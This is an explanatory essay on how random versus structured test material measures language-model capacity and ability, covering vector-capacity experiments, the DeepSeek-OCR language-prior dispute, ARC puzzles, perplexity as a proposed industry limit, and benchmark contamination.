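A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one such vector can carry. They put a single extra vector at the start of the input and, without changing the model's parameters, adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. They repeated this with longer texts until the model got 99% or fewer of the tokens right.

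With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from published books, but for only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. It would be wrong to conclude that the vector holds twice as much when the text is prose. The model can predict part of the prose without any help, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured that remainder directly:

information gain = code length without the vector − code length with the vector

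The gain was about 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 bits for the random words, a difference well within the variation between texts. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave 4,769 bits and the same maximum of 1,568 tokens, so the model's advantage on prose did not come from memorising the books.

Testers who can measure how well a system predicts the material unaided can subtract that from the result instead of using random data. Engineers testing a drive usually can't do this because the compressor is hidden, but anyone who can read a language model's probabilities can calculate the material's code length. Random data remain the simpler choice when those probabilities are unavailable, as with many commercial models.

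The two methods did not always agree. For Pythia-1.4B, an older model, the gain was 793 bits with books and 1,108 bits with random words. The random words could also still be compressed a little, because the models split many of them into several tokens and the end of a word is easier to predict than its beginning. Kuratov and colleagues, who drew the words from a list of 100,000 dictionary words, note that this may slightly overstate the capacity.

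As with parameters, a vector's size in bits is a poor guide to how much information it holds. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could in theory carry 32,768 bits. The measured gain for random words was about 2,265 bits, or 7% of that. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and the model could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 of them.

In both this experiment and the one on parameters, the researchers fitted something to the random data before testing. Morris and colleagues trained the whole network on the random sequences, while Kuratov and colleagues adjusted a vector for each text. The networks could therefore adapt to material they would not normally see, whereas a finished model usually cannot do so in a reading test.

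### The DeepSeek-OCR dispute

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, October 2025) proposed using it to reduce the computation language models need for long inputs. That computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so replacing a page of text with a picture that takes fewer tokens would help. In their system, an encoder converts the picture into "vision tokens", and a language model then writes out the text. The smallest setting, Tiny, uses 64 vision tokens per page, Small uses 100, and Base uses 256.

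Wei and colleagues tested Tiny and Small on 100 English pages with 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. They defined the compression ratio as text tokens divided by vision tokens. The system reproduced the text with about 97% precision at ratios below 10. Precision was still about 60% near a ratio of 20, although that figure comes from only four pages. They suggested that precision fell on longer pages because the layouts were more complex and the letters became blurred.

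This ratio differs from a file compression ratio because tokens vary in how much text they represent. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) found that a Chinese sentence takes 1.71 times as many text tokens as its English equivalent, but only 0.72 times as many image patches. The same picture system could therefore appear to compress one language much more than another.

A larger problem is that the system's language model can fill in letters that the vision tokens don't convey. It does this using a language prior, its knowledge of which words and letters usually follow one another. The prior resembles the hidden compressor in a SandForce drive. Even when the output text is correct, we can't tell how much of it the vision tokens carried.

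In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues tested this with two sets of plain images. The first set showed the text of 112 English pages from the same benchmark. The second replaced the words with strings of two to ten random mixed-case letters. The table gives the average precision for DeepSeek-OCR and some of the other systems they tested.

| System | Ordinary text (%) | Random letters (%) | Fall (points) |
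|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9 | 61.7 | 36.2 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8 | 38.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 | 17.4 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |

PaddleOCR-v5 is a traditional pipeline, in which one component finds the text on the page and another recognises the characters. It serves as a control, like the drives without compression in HotHardware's review. Its result shows that the random letters were legible, so the images can't explain the collapse of the other systems. It is a less complete control than those drives, though, because it doesn't have to compress a page into 64 vision tokens.

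Liang and colleagues conclude that end-to-end systems, which go directly from image to text, depend heavily on language priors and that pipelines do not. The division is less clear than this suggests. They count MonkeyOCR as end-to-end, but Wei and colleagues list a version of it as a pipeline. MinerU, which Liang and colleagues call a pipeline, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single box.

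They also gave DeepSeek-OCR multiple-choice questions about the pages, and it got about 20% right, no better than guessing among four options. This result is weak evidence about compression, because the model's language component got only 27.7% right even when it received the full text, and Wei and colleagues had not trained it to answer questions as a chatbot does.

### Is the missing language prior the whole explanation?

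Random letters remove the help that a language model normally gets from context, but they also change other things, most basically the amount of information on the page. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.7 bits per character. A random mixed-case letter carries log₂ 52 = 5.7 bits. Even allowing for the spaces between words, a page of random letters contains roughly eight times as much information as a page of prose with the same number of characters. This is an advantage in a test of capacity, which is meant to make the vision tokens carry all the information.

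A common word is often a single text token, while a random string such as "qUtjpy" breaks into several, so the language model has to write a longer output for the same number of characters and has more chances to make a mistake. Yao, Liao and colleagues found in *PAR* that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer. Liang and colleagues matched the lengths of the random documents to those of the originals, but they describe no control for the extra tokens.

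Random text is also unlike almost anything in the training data. Wei and colleagues trained their system mainly on real documents, so training rarely required it to copy meaningless strings. It may therefore resemble Delétang and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained compressors, which made random data larger. Random data keep the compression ratio at 1 in a speed test, but the effective ratio can fall below 1 for a system this specialised, in which case its result on random data understates its capacity.

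The breakdown by page length suggests that this happened with DeepSeek-OCR. If the vision tokens had been full, precision should have fallen steeply as pages got longer, because the same number of tokens had to carry more. In Tiny mode, precision fell from 26.8% on pages of 600 to 700 tokens to 11.2% on pages about twice as long, but in Base mode it fell only from 63.5% to 60.2%. Something other than full vision tokens must have caused most of the errors in Base mode.

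Qwen2.5-VL 72B provides further evidence that a model's score can fall sharply on random letters without strong compression. It lost 42 points on them, although Wei and colleagues report that it used 3,949 vision tokens per page on another benchmark, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-OCR in Base mode.

The milder tests by Liang and colleagues are easier to interpret because most of the page stayed normal. In one, they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and precision fell by 11.2 points in Tiny mode, 3.7 in Small and 0.6 in Base. In another, they shuffled the letters within 10% of the words, and precision fell by 11.3, 8.7 and 3.9 points. The system guessed more when it had fewer vision tokens, as we would expect if the language prior fills in what the system can't read from the image. Some errors show the guessing directly, such as reading "ayreadl"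 as "already" and "eepetadr" as "expected".

The results are good evidence that precision on prose does not measure how much text the vision tokens hold. They do not show that the language prior was responsible for all 68 points lost in Tiny mode, so Liang and colleagues go too far in claiming that priors inflate accuracy by 60–80% under compression. A better test would train the system on random strings before testing it on new ones. If precision recovered, the main cause of the loss would be unfamiliarity with random strings. If precision stayed low but rose with the number of vision tokens, the limit would be capacity.

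The prose figure is also useful, as the compressible-data figure was for SandForce drives. Someone who wants to store old conversations as images cares about precision on ordinary conversation. The risk is to names, passwords and numbers, which can't be restored from context. Program code is an intermediate case. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that the main weakness of storing code as images was recognising individual symbols.

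### Later tests of reading and guessing

Wei and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but other researchers have since studied the same question. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-OCR images with increasing amounts of text. Precision was almost perfect at first, then became erratic, and finally collapsed. In the erratic range, moving the page by a few pixels nearly always restored an almost perfect result. The information had reached the system, but the image patch boundaries had cut through letters in unlucky places.

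To test whether small letters caused the final collapse, Zhuang and colleagues showed the system short and long texts at the same letter size. It still failed on the long ones, and they concluded that the text had exceeded the capacity of the vision tokens. That is plausible, but at equal letter size, each patch that contains text covers about the same amount of it in short and long texts. The problem could also be that the language model loses its place during a very long output.

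They tried to remove the language prior by shuffling blocks of text, but they cut each chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* into only four pieces, so nearly every word kept its normal neighbours. Precision was similar for novels, laws, letters and three other kinds of writing, and they took this as a sign that the system relied on the image. But all six were ordinary English prose, which a language model can predict about equally well. Their capacity limits therefore apply to prose and may be much too high for random text.

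Two other studies changed the text at a finer scale. One of them, *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), altered Greek and Arabic texts before turning them into images, so the correct answer was always what the image showed. It disrupted the order of words in one test and the letters within words in another, so a model's expectations about sentences can be separated from its expectations about spelling. The systems tested included DeepSeek-OCR.

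*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) compared traditional OCR programs with vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also accept images. Altering words raised the error rate of the traditional programs by at most 0.72 percentage points, and that of most general-purpose VLMs by 0.59 to 3.44 points. These effects are far smaller than the falls on pages of random letters, but the type of error is more informative than the size. The study distinguished ordinary misreadings, which are within two characters of the altered word, from cases where a system rewrote the word. The traditional programs never rewrote an altered word, while most VLMs rewrote a substantial share of them. Unfamiliar text or a longer output could produce garbled letters, but is less likely to produce a sensible word that isn't on the page. This supports the central claim of Liang and colleagues but doesn't confirm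 their numbers.

### Random values in long texts

Random data also help test whether a model can find something in a long input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave models a long list of paired random identifiers and asked them to return the second identifier of a pair when given the first. Several models did worse when the pair was in the middle of the list than when it was near the beginning or end.

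The random identifiers serve the same purpose as random packets. A model might answer a question about a real fact from its training data, without reading the input. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a similar task for this reason, and varies the punctuation inside the identifiers, for example by replacing hyphens with "&". Random identifiers prevent the model from relying on prior knowledge, but their format may still affect the score, so testers should report the format, just as Fabini and Morton want network testers to report the payload.

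More recent tests often hide one random number in ordinary prose. *KV-Fold* (2026), which presents a method for processing long texts in chunks, inserted a sentence giving the "magic number" for an uncommon word into 16,384 tokens from a book. The number had five random digits, so a blind guess would almost never succeed. With the new method, the model Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the number in every trial, at every distance. It never retrieved the number when it processed the chunks in isolation, which confirms that the answer had to come from the earlier text. However, each position had only 20 trials, and a system that succeeds 90% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in eight.

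A random answer that is impossible to guess in advance can still be easy to guess once the model has seen the text. If a book contains only one "magic number", a model can find it by looking for the sentence that doesn't belong, without using the word in the question. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) makes this shortcut harder by hiding four seven-digit numbers in a collection of essays. Each number has a label of four hyphenated words, and the labels share zero to three words. In the most difficult version, the model must distinguish labels that differ in only one word.

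Before reading the essays, a model would need about 23 bits to specify the right number. Once it has found all four numbers, it needs only 2 bits to pick the right one, and a random choice among them is right a quarter of the time. A score of 25% on this test could therefore come from a model that finds every number but can't tell the labels apart.

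## Why can a test of ability not simply use random items?

Random material suits experiments on storage and reading because they measure how much a network can hold or copy. Most benchmarks test whether a model can do something, such as solve an equation or find the fault in a program. If testers applied the speed-test rule literally to these benchmarks, they would make the answers random as well as the questions, and a model could not use the ability being tested to work out the answers.

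### What a random answer key measures

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions with four options each and picks the correct option by rolling a four-sided die. The questions then contain no information about the answers. A system that has never seen the key will get about 25% right, however clever it is. If it has memorised a share m of the key and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m)/4

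A score of 40% would mean that the system had memorised 20% of the key. This test measures memorisation very well, but it does not measure ability.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The classifiers learned the labels of nearly all the training photographs, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

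On an ordinary test, a system can also work some answers out. If it can solve a share a of the items it has not memorised, and guesses the remainder, the formula becomes

score = m + (1 − m) × (a + (1 − a)/4)

A single score can't determine two unknowns. All four systems in this table would score 70%:

| Share of items memorised (m) | Share of the other items it can solve (a) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
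| 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 40% | 33% | 70% |
| 60% | 0% | 70% |

A random answer key removes the ambiguity by setting a to zero, but the tester needs m to be zero. An ability involves using some relation between question and answer, and a random key destroys that relation. Speed tests don't have this problem, because a link's task is the same whatever string it carries.

The questions can still be random. If a random number generator picked both factors in 4,817 × 362, the answer would still follow from them by a rule.

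### Masters and beginners at the chessboard

Psychology's best-known comparison of structured and random material comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When a position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed roughly 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three players placed only three or four correctly.

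Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. On their account, everyone can keep only a handful of chunks in mind at once, but a master's chunks contain more pieces. They found the boundaries between chunks by timing the players, who tended to pause for more than two seconds before starting a new chunk. In terms of conditional complexity, a real position has a short description for someone who knows the common patterns, but a random position does not.

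A tester who used only random, incompressible positions would conclude that the master was no better than the beginner. That would be about right for short-term memory but very wrong for chess ability. With the SandForce drives, compressible data hid the differences between products and random data revealed them. With chess players, random positions hide the difference, because knowing the patterns is a large part of what makes someone a master.

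Chase and Simon had only three players, too few to detect a small advantage for strong players on random positions. In *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players generally kept some lead on random positions, though a much smaller one than on real positions. This is probably because a random arrangement contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and strong players know more patterns. Sala and Gobet (2017) combined studies from several fields of expertise and found an average correlation of 0.41 between skill and the recall of random material. Randomising therefore removes most of an expert's advantage, but testers can't assume that it removes all of it.

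Gobet and Simon also tried a gentler change in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996), reflecting real positions so that left became right. Reflection preserves nearly all the relations of attack and defence, yet players recalled the reflected positions less well. Gobet and Simon inferred that a chunk is a pattern on particular squares and not just a set of relations between pieces. Random positions could not have shown this, because they destroy the relations and the familiar locations at once.

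### A digit span of 79

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon studied one student, SF, in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). An experimenter read random digits aloud at one per second, and SF repeated them. The next sequence was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. SF's span rose from an ordinary 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half.

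SF was a keen runner and had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that made poor running times. Ericsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving him sequences that did not fit running times, and his span fell almost back to where it had started. When the sequences were made entirely of plausible running times, his span rose by about a fifth. When they switched him from digits to letters after three months of training, he could repeat only about six consonants.

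SF's code helped him remember more random digits without compressing them. Seven random digits contain 23 bits of information and 79 contain 262, and no code can shorten random digits on average. The limit on short-term memory seems to apply to the number of groups rather than the number of bits, and practice had taught SF to tie each group to something he already knew. So the test did not measure a fixed capacity, even though the digits were incompressible. Ericsson and colleagues needed the letters as a control to show that his general memory span had stayed the same.

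Neither line of research dealt with AI, so applying it to benchmarks is an extrapolation, though it seems a safe one for the main point. Random material comes close to isolating memory capacity when the person has no trained method for handling it, and it does so by excluding the skill that makes someone an expert.

### Sequences graded by complexity

A sequence with an obvious pattern needs no skill to continue, and a random one can't be continued, so useful items must lie in between. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, turned this idea into a scale of difficulty. In the C-test, which he described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000), the test-taker gives the next letter in a series. An item of complexity 9 is "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. An item of complexity 12 is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", where the answer is g. The second is harder because it alternates between two series,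 one moving backwards through the alphabet from a to z, y and x, and the other moving forwards two letters at a time.

The complexity figure comes from a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also charges for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of the program + log₂ of its running time) over all programs that print x

The extra term makes the measure computable. A search can try programs in order of their total score and abandon any that run too long, whereas a search for the shortest program might run forever on one that never stops. The designers also had to exclude series with two equally simple rules that lead to different next letters. When they gave the test to 65 people, the results correlated at 0.77 with those of a conventional IQ test.

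Random letters are at the far end of this scale and are useless as test items because they have no rule shorter than the series itself, so no continuation is more correct than another. Finzi and colleagues make a related distinction for training data, using "epiplexity" to mean the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Random data have the highest possible entropy but almost no epiplexity.

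However, structure alone does not make a good test. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of less than a thousand lines that reached roughly the average human score on several IQ tests. They knew what types of question the tests contained and wrote routines for them. The program had memorised no items, but nobody would call it as intelligent as an average person. A tester has to ask where the system's short descriptions came from, and whether its developer supplied them.

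### Chollet's argument and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet made that question central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at any one task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Intelligence in his sense is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages, his measure for a system that reaches a required level of skill at a task is

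intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the shortest solution to the training examples. If the test repeats the training examples, this share is zero, so a memorised item adds nothing to the measure, however hard it looks. An item with a random answer also adds nothing, because a system could reach the required skill only if it already had the answer.

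Every term in the formula is a description length, so the formula can't be computed exactly for a real system. Chollet therefore built a benchmark based on the same ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the input grid into the output grid, for example by colouring every enclosed area yellow. The test-taker then gets one more input grid and has to produce the whole output grid, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

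Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* why the design is useful for studying how much a system can learn from few examples. Each puzzle uses a different rule, but the rules share some concepts, and every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The puzzles need few priors and are very easy for people. The design is meant to start test-takers with roughly the same knowledge, so that differences in score reflect how well they find the new rule.

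Liao and Gu showed in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) how far compression alone can get on these puzzles. Their method treats a puzzle, including the missing answer, as a file to compress:

1. Start a small network of about 76,000 parameters with random values. It has seen no other puzzle.
2. Let the network draw all the grids of the puzzle from a set of internal numbers.
3. Adjust the network and the numbers to reduce the total code length, which is the bits needed to specify the numbers plus the bits needed to correct the errors in the known grids.
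4. Read off what the network draws in place of the missing grid.

The method solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and about 35% of the training puzzles, taking around 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card. These percentages are modest, but the network could not have memorised any of the answers because its only data was the puzzle it was solving. "Compression alone" is a slight exaggeration, because Liao and Gu designed the network so that swapping colours or rotating the grids would make no difference to it, which is a prior in Chollet's terms.

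Vakde's system also starts from scratch, but it trains on all the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It reached 44% on the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half on one graphics card, which suggests that learning the common concepts across puzzles helps. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, it scored 7%. Vakde excludes large language models and methods that rely on large amounts of synthetic data from the comparison. OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 76% on a partly private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, after training that included many of the public ones. By Chollet's definition, that score is not directly comparable to Liao and Gu's 20%, because o3 had far more prior experience.

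### Does better compression of text go with higher ability?

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, is training in compression, as Greene notes in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). If compressing text depends on finding structure in it, then a model that compresses new text better should also do better on benchmarks.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues compared the scores of about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics with the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent text from matching fields. The correlation between code length and average benchmark score was around −0.95 in each field. Du et al. (2024) argue that code length also indicates a model's ability better than its size does. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can end up with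 different losses if their developers divide it differently between parameters and data. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored higher on the benchmark MMLU than GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

A correlation across models doesn't show that compression is ability, because developers who spend more on computation and data improve both. The models Huang and colleagues studied also come from a period when pretraining accounted for most of what a model could do. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to problems.

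Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the link on 19 newer reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. Each had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Ivanov predicted this score from the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date of the finished one, which together explained 90% of the variation.

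At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release. The best models with downloadable weights gained 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of these models' recent progress does not show up in how well they compress text.

### The dispute over perplexity as a limit

This became a practical matter in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a compression measure as a basis for limiting AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most current techniques as ways of harnessing the results of a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*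 (2026) that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

OpenAI's leaders backed the idea a week later. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Their post didn't name a first limit or anyone who would check compliance.

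Pachocki published losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The company had kept this code out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The scale uses natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A seemingly small improvement in predicting the next piece of code has accompanied an enormous change in what models can do.

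Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. One objection to the graph is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov's results make this less of a worry, because perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous set were strongly correlated and led to much the same conclusion. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the further concerns that the set of test code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

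Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his objections, loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by how they train and test, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

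Kaplan's figures support the first objection well. They set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 compresses the test code better than any of the others but scores lower than o1 and o3, whose lead comes from later training. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart.

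Perplexity therefore seems to measure one stage of training well but the finished system poorly. A limit based on it could still be useful, since a cap on perplexity could roughly halve the pace of progress if Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies. But Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap, when developers could improve systems only through reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use. Kaplan's third objection gives a reason to expect a smaller effect, since developers would shift their effort to those methods. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for a second measure, and Kaplan wants to combine several.

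### Why the text must be new but not random

Loss does not separate learned structure from stored text, so it can only measure ability on text the model hasn't stored. If a model has memorised a share q of the test text and predicts the memorised part perfectly, the measured loss is

measured loss = (1 − q) × loss on new text

If a model with GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 had memorised 3% of the test code, its measured loss would be 0.877, almost the same as GPT-4.5's. This is hypothetical, and there is no sign that it happened. The differences between models are so small that a little contamination could look like a new generation of pretraining.

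Random text would rule out memorisation, but it could not distinguish strong models from weak ones. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the best possible loss on random tokens is the natural logarithm of 200,000, or 12.2. A weak model could match the best model by giving every token the same probability. The test text has to be new to every model but contain structure that a better model can find.

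OpenAI gets such text by using private code. Keeping the test files out of training may not be enough, because programmers reuse code, and a function in a test file may also appear in a training file. Outsiders also can't repeat a measurement made on private text. Each company uses its own code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the values. Ivanov used text from after the knowledge cutoff (the date at which training data ends) of every model in the study. Others can collect similar text, but it will no longer be new to models trained later.

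A cap on perplexity would also give developers a reason to make a model look worse, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they gain if contamination makes it look better. Using new text would not prevent this. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise. To detect subtler versions of this trick, someone would have to examine how the company trained the model. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's reply, unlike either of the OpenAI essays, raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

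## How much have memorised items raised AI benchmark scores?

In most measurements on released models, memorised items raised scores by 0 to about 15 percentage points, although a few models may have gained more. The effect varies because some models have memorised far more than others, and because memorisation adds little to a model's score if it would have got most of the items right anyway.

### Why recall adds less than compression

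The earlier formula for four-option questions becomes simpler, and covers any format, if a includes lucky guesses. With m still the share of items that a model recalls, and a now the share of the other items that it gets right, its score is as follows, provided the recalled items are as hard as the rest:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that recalls a quarter of the items scores 25% + 75% × 60% = 70%. Recall only helps with items the model would otherwise have got wrong, so the gain is m × (1 − a), where m is the share of items recalled and a is the true accuracy. The gain is smaller if the model mostly recalls items it could have solved anyway.

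Hidden compression can raise a measured speed with no such limit. If a device on a 10 Mbit/s link can shrink a share m of a file to almost nothing, the transfer takes about 1 − m of the normal time, and the apparent speed is about 10/(1 − m) Mbit/s.

| Share recalled or compressed away | Apparent speed of a 10 Mbit/s link | Score at 60% true accuracy | Score at 90% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
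| 0% | 10 Mbit/s | 60% | 90% |
| 25% | 13.3 Mbit/s | 70% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 20 Mbit/s | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 100 Mbit/s | 96% | 99% |

Memorisation and compression look more alike if we count errors. If a model recalls a fraction m of the items and answers the rest with accuracy a, its error rate is (1 − m) × (1 − a), so recall reduces errors by the same factor as compression reduces transfer time. A model that goes from 90% to 95% by recalling half the items has halved its errors, which could easily decide a comparison between two strong models.

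We can also use the formula in reverse. If a model scores s on the published items and a on new items of equal difficulty, the share it recalled is

m = (s − a)/(1 − a)

The hard part is finding new items of equal difficulty.

### Rebuilt tests and the problem of difficulty

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks in which a program names what a picture shows. They drew new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Researchers had been tuning their programs against the original test pictures for almost ten years. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet pictures.

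Recht and colleagues thought it unlikely that years of tuning had fitted the programs to the old pictures, because the ranking of the programs hardly changed and the better ones, which were mostly newer and had more opportunity to adapt, tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the best program fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The argument from smaller losses is weaker than it looks, since the formula above also predicts a smaller loss for better programs if all of them benefit from the same share of items. More convincingly, the programs got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores when tested on only the easiest of the newly collected pictures, so small differences in how people select pictures could account for the whole fall.

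Such differences can arise even when researchers try to match the difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-examined the new ImageNet pictures using selection frequency, the share of people who agree that a picture fits its label. If only a few people judge each picture, some pictures get a high selection frequency by luck, and a test set matched on this measure is harder than intended. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points that programs had lost.

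The best-known study of this kind on language models took more care to match difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models to resemble GSM8K, the school maths problems OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1), so the new test was probably no harder.

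Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more points, which suggests memorisation, but that probability explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Even the models whose scores fell most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got more than half of the new problems right. By the formula, it would have recalled about an eighth of GSM8K.

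The scores of the leading 2024 models hardly fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models reason well enough to do without memorised answers, or that their developers filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula supports this explanation, since the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K and a model with a true accuracy of 95% gains only 2.5 points by recalling half the test. The small gap therefore shows that the models' scores were about right, but it is weak evidence about whether they had seen the problems.

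### Half-finished problems

One way to test recall without having to match difficulty is to show a model part of a published problem and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with several maths benchmarks, including MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it produced the rest word for word.

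| Benchmark | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only this much of them. It completed none of the newer problems in LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, so a general ability to guess how maths problems end cannot explain its results. It also recalled almost none of MinervaMath, even though that benchmark dates from 2022 and the model could have trained on it.

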